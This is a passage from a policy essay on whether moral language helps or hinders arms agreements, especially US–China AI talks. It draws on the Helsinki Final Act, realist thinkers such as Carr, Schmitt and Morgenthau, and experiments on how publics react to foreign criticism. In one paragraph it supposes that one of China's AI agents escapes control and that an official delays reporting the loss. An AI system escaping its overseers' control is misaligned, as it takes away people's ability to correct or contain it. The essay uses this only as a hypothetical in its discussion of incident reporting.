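We have good reasons to doubt how much the Helsinki Final Act caused. The police arrested Yuri Orlov, the founder of the Moscow Helsinki Group, in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp. By September 1982 so few of the group's members were still free that they disbanded it. For the first decade, the consequences of breaking the Act's human rights promise were too mild to stop the Soviet government. Major change came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, and he had other motives, including a stagnant economy and an expensive arms race. The American scholars Stephen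 Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the end of the Cold War mostly to these material pressures.

Economic decline alone does not explain Gorbachev's reforms, since a government can reform its economy and go on imprisoning its critics, as China did. The Helsinki Final Act may have influenced what kind of reform he chose. But Helsinki offers limited support for premise 3, because the promise slowly affected how a government treated its own citizens, while an arms agreement has to work before the other side loses patience.

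### Who could impose the cost today?

Washington has many potential critics. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international efforts to pace AI development, the Center for American Progress reports. State prosecutors have investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and campaigners have sued to make the administration publish its framework for testing AI models. But these critics are mostly angry about unsafe products and secrecy. If a president broke a promise to China to build a better weapon, many voters might approve, which could make *c* negative.

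In Beijing, senior scientists have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, according to Sheehan's 2024 article, and several have warned publicly about catastrophic risks. They can advise the leadership, but accusing it of breaking its word would be a serious risk for them. Foreign opinion may matter more. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026 and wants other countries to accept its leadership, so a proven violation could embarrass it in front of them.

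In January 2023, a Moscow court ordered the Moscow Helsinki Group to dissolve. Russia had already accepted isolation from most of Europe over Ukraine, and one more accusation of hypocrisy is unlikely to change its weapons policy. China or India might have more influence if either objected.

Unequal penalties for breaking a promise are a problem for any agreement. Suppose Avaria would lose 1.5 by breaking its promise and Belmark only 0.5. Belmark's threshold is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it builds. Avaria expects this and builds too, leaving it with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of the 2 it would have had without a promise. A government with a free press therefore has a reason to avoid moral promises to a government without one.

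Avaria's critics might forgive it for building if Belmark had built as well. That would keep Avaria from suffering for Belmark's cheating, but it would also weaken the promise. If *c* applies only when Avaria builds alone, a value of 1.5 lowers the threshold only to 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### Why inspections and moral language need each other

Breaking a promise hurts a government only if someone finds out, so the expected penalty, *c*, is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the damage that follows. If exposure would do Belmark 3 units of damage and outsiders have a 50 percent chance of detecting the drones, *c* is 1.5, and an agreement is possible. If they have a 10 percent chance, *c* is 0.3, and Belmark builds the drones no matter how strongly it has condemned such weapons.

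Inspectors can establish that a government broke a rule, but they cannot make anyone care that it did. Iraq, for example, faced few consequences when its use of gas was exposed in the 1980s.

Moral language and detection can also strengthen each other directly. Shame makes insiders more likely to talk, and inspectors' findings make denial harder, although Russia's support for Syria shows that a determined ally can still reject the findings. For rules on autonomous drones, detection is the weaker factor, and stronger moral language would not make up for that weakness.

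### Do moral terms get in the way?

Critics argue that moral terms slow practical talks. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject for the American and Chinese governments, which both want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas China's use of AI against dissidents complicates discussions of AI misuse. The two governments would never set up an incident channel if American negotiators first had to settle what counts as repression.

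Yet most of the recorded failures have had causes that dropping moral terms such as "dignity" would not fix. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the official American–Chinese talks of May 2024 "shambolic" and blames poor preparation. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. Xiao Qian puts more weight on sanctions and technology restrictions.

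Practical talks sometimes use moral terms too. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the Brookings and Tsinghua experts came to agree, through their interest-based dialogue, that AI weapons should respect distinction and proportionality. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences but also expected the countries to discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Helsinki Final Act combined human rights with a confidence-building measure, under which states gave 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops.

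The critics' better argument is that shame could keep governments from admitting their accidents, which an incident channel needs them to do. Suppose the United States and China have both declared that losing control of an AI system is a betrayal of humanity. If one of China's AI agents escapes, the official who should call Washington would be confessing to a disgrace, so he may wait and hope nobody notices. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not pass their names to the regulator. Rivals could treat AI accidents in the same way and save moral condemnation for deliberate acts, although a government that launched an attack would then have good reason to call it an accident.

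## The objection that universal values serve the powerful

Some critics argue that strong states use moral words like "humanity", "peace" and "rights" to get their way. If so, the moral language that rival states share is something else they can use against each other, and a weaker state would be foolish to rely on it.

### Carr, Schmitt and Morgenthau

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the former British diplomat E. H. Carr argued that the principles Western statesmen thought universal, such as free trade, disarmament and collective security, suited countries that already had what they wanted. Free trade appeals to the country with the best factories, and peace appeals to the country that won the last war. Carr called such principles "unconscious reflexions of national policy" (quoted in Wilson, 2009, *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*).

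Carr wrote that privileged groups claim "in perfect sincerity" that everyone's interests are in harmony, so he was not accusing these statesmen of lying. Matt Domsalla, an American major, copied the passage into his notes on the book.

The German lawyer Carl Schmitt made a harsher argument in *The Concept of the Political*, which first appeared in 1927. He thought that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. Humanity has no enemy, because an enemy is also human, so a state that fights "for humanity" claims a word that belongs equally to its opponent. Adapting a saying of the French anarchist Proudhon, Schmitt wrote that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." He argued that such a state treats its opponent as an outlaw and a monster, and so feels obliged to destroy him instead of stopping once he has been driven back behind his borders.

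Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes that his support for the regime is the main reason scholars dispute the value of his work. That support does not refute his argument, but the regime's crimes reveal a gap in it, because they show that governments can treat their enemies as monsters without using the language of universal values. The Nazis despised the idea of a common humanity and murdered millions of people whom they called subhuman.

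Hans Morgenthau, a German-born American scholar, was more moderate. His example was the Western refusal to recognize China's Communist government after 1949. Western governments faced a moral question, whether Beijing lived up to their principles, and a political question, whether to deal with it anyway. In *Six Principles of Political Realism*, Morgenthau (1978) accepted that properly examining interests and power might also have led them to refuse. He objected that they had let the moral answer settle the political question without that examination. Cristol (2009), in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau*, warns that students who read only the six principles often conclude that Morgenthau had no interest in morality.

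The three writers' arguments can be combined as follows:

1. A strong state wants something for itself.
2. It describes what it wants as good for humanity, sincerely or not.
3. Anyone who resists then looks like a wrongdoer, and not like a rival with interests of his own.
4. Governments can bargain with a rival, but a bargain with a wrongdoer looks like a betrayal.

Therefore universal language helps the strong and makes agreement harder.

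This argument contains three complaints that each need different evidence: that governments do not mean what they say, that they apply their principles to enemies but not to friends, and that moral talk makes compromise harder.

### Does it matter whether governments mean it?

Insincerity is the least serious of these complaints. Soviet leaders did not mean what they signed at Helsinki, but dissidents still quoted it. A selfish motive also does not make a principle false. Britain had the most merchant ships in the nineteenth century, so it gained the most from suppressing piracy, but this also made other countries' sailors safer.

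Carr's version is harder to answer, because a sincere person may not notice that his principles favor his own side. The best remedy is to ask who would gain from each rule. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons would leave every arsenal as it is and require each government to give up little. A freeze on training larger AI models would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. Carr's suspicion applies much more to the freeze, even if the people proposing it sincerely fear what larger models could do.

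Carr wanted morality in politics. The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* describes how he separates morality from power and then brings them together again. He thought pure realism offered only a struggle for power, and that people who had seen through one utopia would need to build another. His own utopia was a planned, socialist international order. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* adds that he asked for respect for justice as well as power.

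Carr's judgment of actual governments should caution anyone who admires his method. He saw clearly how British principles served British interests, but he gave Hitler the benefit of the doubt. As Wilson points out, Carr's main policy recommendation was appeasement, which Britain had abandoned toward Germany before the book was printed.

### Double standards

The complaint about double standards is largely true. In October 2023 King Abdullah of Jordan said that the world would condemn cutting off food and water to civilians anywhere except in Gaza. Many critics have since contrasted Western condemnation of Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities with the weapons Western governments supplied to Israel.

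AI has given critics a new example to support this charge. If reports about Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza are right, Israeli officers hardly met the American experts' definition of human control. The Israeli army disputes the reports, and the White House said in April 2024 that it was looking into them. If an American diplomat accused Russia of leaving targeting decisions to software, someone would likely ask what Washington had concluded about Israel.

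Targeting software makes double standards especially easy. A government can accept its ally's account of how carefully officers checked the software's output and reject its enemy's account, without saying anything that others can prove false.

China benefits from selective judgment too. In *Be My Friendly Reviewers*, Lu analyzed the text of more than 90,000 reports from the UN's regular human rights reviews. Countries with strong economic ties to China through its overseas development projects tended to judge China's human rights record more gently.

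But people who complain about a double standard usually want the same standard applied to everyone. Failing to apply the rule against careless killing to an ally is wrong only if the rule is a good one. The charge of hypocrisy is a reason to doubt the motives of a state that applies the rule selectively, and also a reason to apply the rule more widely.

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, found evidence that accusations of hypocrisy can even strengthen a rule. In *Call Me By Your Name* (2025), he shows that the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, printed almost twice as many stories as usual about American racism in the four weeks after the United States criticized human rights in China. He then tested how such stories affect Chinese readers in two online experiments, with 409 people in 2018 and 974 in 2019. Some participants read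 about discrimination against minorities in the United States, and others read neutral information about minorities around the world.

In the larger experiment, the American story raised the share of people with a negative view of the United States from 59 to 69 percent, and the share reporting the highest level of patriotism from 66 to 75 percent. Both changes would have suited the Party. But readers also rated discrimination in China almost 7 points higher on a 100-point scale, and were slightly more willing to support policies protecting minorities. The effects were small, the participants were mostly educated city dwellers, and some may have given the answers they thought respectable. Still, the story made them think about the standard as well as the country that had broken it.

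### When criticism makes a government more popular

Leaders can compromise more easily if their citizens do not see compromise as surrender. Foreign criticism could therefore make agreements harder to reach if the criticism leads people to defend their government.

In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) tested whether people's response to moral criticism of their country depends on who makes it. He randomly divided 1,200 Chinese internet users into three groups. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticized women's rights in China and called on the Chinese government to improve them, another read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and the third read nothing. The American criticism reduced dissatisfaction with women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points. The African Union's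 criticism had no effect.

At the end of the survey, the spokeswoman added that the Chinese government was to blame, not the Chinese people. The effect of the American criticism then disappeared. This suggests that respondents had been defending their country more than its rulers. But they were answering the same question for the second time, so their annoyance may have worn off.

Chinese editors seem to understand how useful foreign criticism can be. Gruffydd-Jones found at least 228 cases in which the *People's Daily* reported foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011. It mainly reported American criticism, especially when relations were tense, and preferred general criticism to criticism of specific abuses.

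A later experiment complicates this. For *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (2026), Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 whether they wanted to read an article about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, foreign students getting vaccinated, or monster movies. About a third chose the criticism, and they were less nationalist than the others. He then randomly assigned everyone, regardless of their choice, to read either the criticism or the article about movies.

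The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, satisfaction with the central government rose by 3 percentage points, and belief that China is a democracy rose by 5.2. A backlash may therefore depend on exposing people to criticism they would rather avoid, which a government that controls the media can easily do. Yet among these reluctant readers, support for independent inquiries into how China had handled the outbreak also rose by 5 to 6 points.

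Other researchers have found conflicting results. Gruffydd-Jones lists experiments in which people who heard foreign criticism became more critical of their own government, and others, in countries including China and Israel, in which they became more supportive. The critics, subjects and countries all varied, so it is hard to tell why the results differed. The experiments also measure what citizens think minutes after reading a few sentences, so they do not show whether leaders become less willing to sign an agreement.

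### Friends, enemies and timing

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks that the effect of moral criticism depends mostly on the relationship between the government making it and the government receiving it. She explains in Public Seminar that a government risks little by condemning an enemy, and that doing so pleases voters and may damage the enemy's reputation. Governments therefore criticize enemies most, but an enemy knows these motives and has little reason to listen. Criticism of a friend is more likely to work. It puts a valuable relationship at risk, so the government making it probably means what it says, and the friend has more to lose by ignoring it.

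UN records fit this pattern. In the first 20 sessions of the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments made about 41,000 recommendations to one another, and each state decided which to accept. States accepted 96 percent of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for little, but only 56 percent of those that demanded a change in behavior. They were more likely to accept a demand from a partner than a very similar one from a state they had weaker ties with. But UPR Info, a group that monitors the process, estimated that two and a half years later states had at least partly carried out only 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted, and 19 percent of those they had not accepted. Part of that gap must exist because states accept what they already plan to do.

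Terman's example of a backlash is Uganda, where legislators proposed harsh punishments for homosexuality in 2009. Western governments condemned the bill, and some suspended aid. Ugandan politicians then presented the bill as a defense of national sovereignty, and President Museveni, who apparently preferred a milder solution, found it hard to back down. A court struck down the resulting law on a technicality in 2014, but Uganda passed a similar one in 2023.

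Jack Snyder, another American political scientist, explained such reactions in *Backlash against Naming and Shaming* (2020). When people hear that foreigners find their customs shameful, they feel that the critics have lowered their status, and they get angry. Local leaders who benefit from the customs can turn this anger into support. Snyder advises reformers to rely less on shame and more on building coalitions of people who would gain from rights. He argues from psychology and historical cases, so his work explains how a backlash happens better than it estimates how often one occurs.

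According to ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices*, the Chinese government makes enormous efforts to suppress foreign criticism because it wants its citizens to see that the world respects it. It would have no reason to do this if the criticism only helped it. In September 1993, nine days before the vote on the host of the 2000 Olympics, China released its most famous dissident, Wei Jingsheng, six months early. Wei credited international pressure, according to Inkstick's *Protest Projection Part II*. Beijing lost the vote, and the police detained him again the following year. Liu Xiaobo, who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, died in custody in 2017. Pressure seems to have helped Wei because China wanted something from other countries by a certain date.

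The history of arms control also suggests that moral criticism does not rule out compromise. In May 1988 President Reagan invited Soviet dissidents to the American ambassador's residence in Moscow, and on the same trip he and Gorbachev completed the ratification of the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. An earlier attempt to make a deal depend on a moral demand went worse. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement a few weeks later. These cases support Morgenthau's advice to keep the moral question separate from the question of making a deal, which states can do without giving up moral criticism.

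### Is AI safety a way to hold China back?

Carr's objection is easy to apply to American writing about "AI for democracies". Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, from the start of the Biden administration, recommends cooperation among "like-minded democracies". It objects to China's use of AI for repressive surveillance, but it also raises concerns about foreign markets becoming less receptive to American products and about regulations that discriminate against American companies. It praises the open, global system of innovation that made the United States the leader in AI. Washington later restricted China's access to advanced chips, so its commitment to openness had limits. This explains why Chinese officials suspect that American principles reflect more than concern for the people under surveillance, though it doesn't make the surveillance acceptable.

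The same suspicion now extends to AI safety. Before the official talks of September 2026, a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. In July, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept", probably a reference to American export controls. His warning also applies to Beijing, which defends its surveillance of Uyghurs on grounds of national security.

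Beijing's fear is reasonable to the extent that an agreed slowdown would leave American companies ahead. But Trump has the opposite fear, that Beijing wants to slow the United States down. Each government notices what its own side would lose under a limit. Chinese scientists do not seem to regard AI safety as an American trick, since their monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI grew by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures Thorbecke cites from the research group Concordia AI.

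Carr would have expected the strongest state to preach universal principles, but at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. The states that want universal rules are mostly weaker ones, as they were at The Hague in 1899 and in the October vote on autonomous weapons. Carr could reply that American interests also explain this refusal, because a country in the lead doesn't need rules. That may be true, but if his theory can explain both preaching and refusing to preach, it is little help in judging whether a particular rule is good.

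Schmitt's warning is most relevant to extreme proposals for enforcement. In 2023 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for an international ban on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center to enforce it. A state that did this would be fighting in the name of humanity, quite possibly against a rival. Schmitt wrote that humanity has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", but an AI system that nobody could control might be such an enemy. Even so, a government could exaggerate the danger to cripple a competitor. Its warning would be more credible if several rivals had examined the evidence and agreed.

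### Milder words and what they leave out

No experiment has compared how officials in rival states react to "dignity", "safety" and "human control", but research on criticism offers some indirect guidance. Gruffydd-Jones recommends that neutral states or organizations lead the criticism and direct it at specific abuses and individual leaders instead of whole countries. By the same reasoning, a term that describes a danger to everyone should provoke less resistance than one that implies a fault in a country's political system.

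| Term | Who resists it, and why | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic values | China, because a one-party state cannot meet the standard | Abuses by elected governments |
| Human rights | China, when rivals apply the words to Xinjiang; the United States, when the UN reviews its own record | Very little, on paper |
| AI safety | Officials on both sides who suspect a plan to slow them down | Harm from AI that works as its owner intended |
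| Human control | Few governments reject the phrase, but several resist new legal duties based on it | Abuses that people order deliberately |

The phrase "human control" probably causes the least trouble. Xi uses it, American officials use something close to it, and neither side accuses the other of anything by using it.

An agreement that required only safety, accuracy and human control would still allow a state to detain people for peaceful protest. Suppose an interior ministry puts protest organizers on a watch list, and software at a railway station checks travelers against it. The software makes no mistakes. An officer who knows how it works spends ten minutes checking each match and can overrule it. He then detains a woman because she organized a peaceful march. The system meets all three requirements, so she can object only in the language of rights.

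People whose rights are in dispute can easily lose foreign support. In the survey experiments behind *Does Defiance Work*, Americans learned that Japan or China had rejected criticism of its human rights record. This reduced their support for the local people whose rights were at issue. If American officials also kept quiet about these people to protect an AI agreement, even fewer Americans would have a reason to think about them.

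One solution is for American and Chinese negotiators to discuss only human control and specific dangers, while UN bodies and other governments raise questions of rights. Suitable critics may be hard to find, because many of China's partners depend on its money. UChicago News' *When does shaming work* reports that Terman wants leaders to be willing to risk their ties with friends and allies, which few like to do.

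Whether a deal harms the woman in the station also depends on its terms. An arms agreement that does not mention surveillance leaves her no worse off, but she would be worse off if Washington promised, in return for Chinese cooperation, to stop asking about her.
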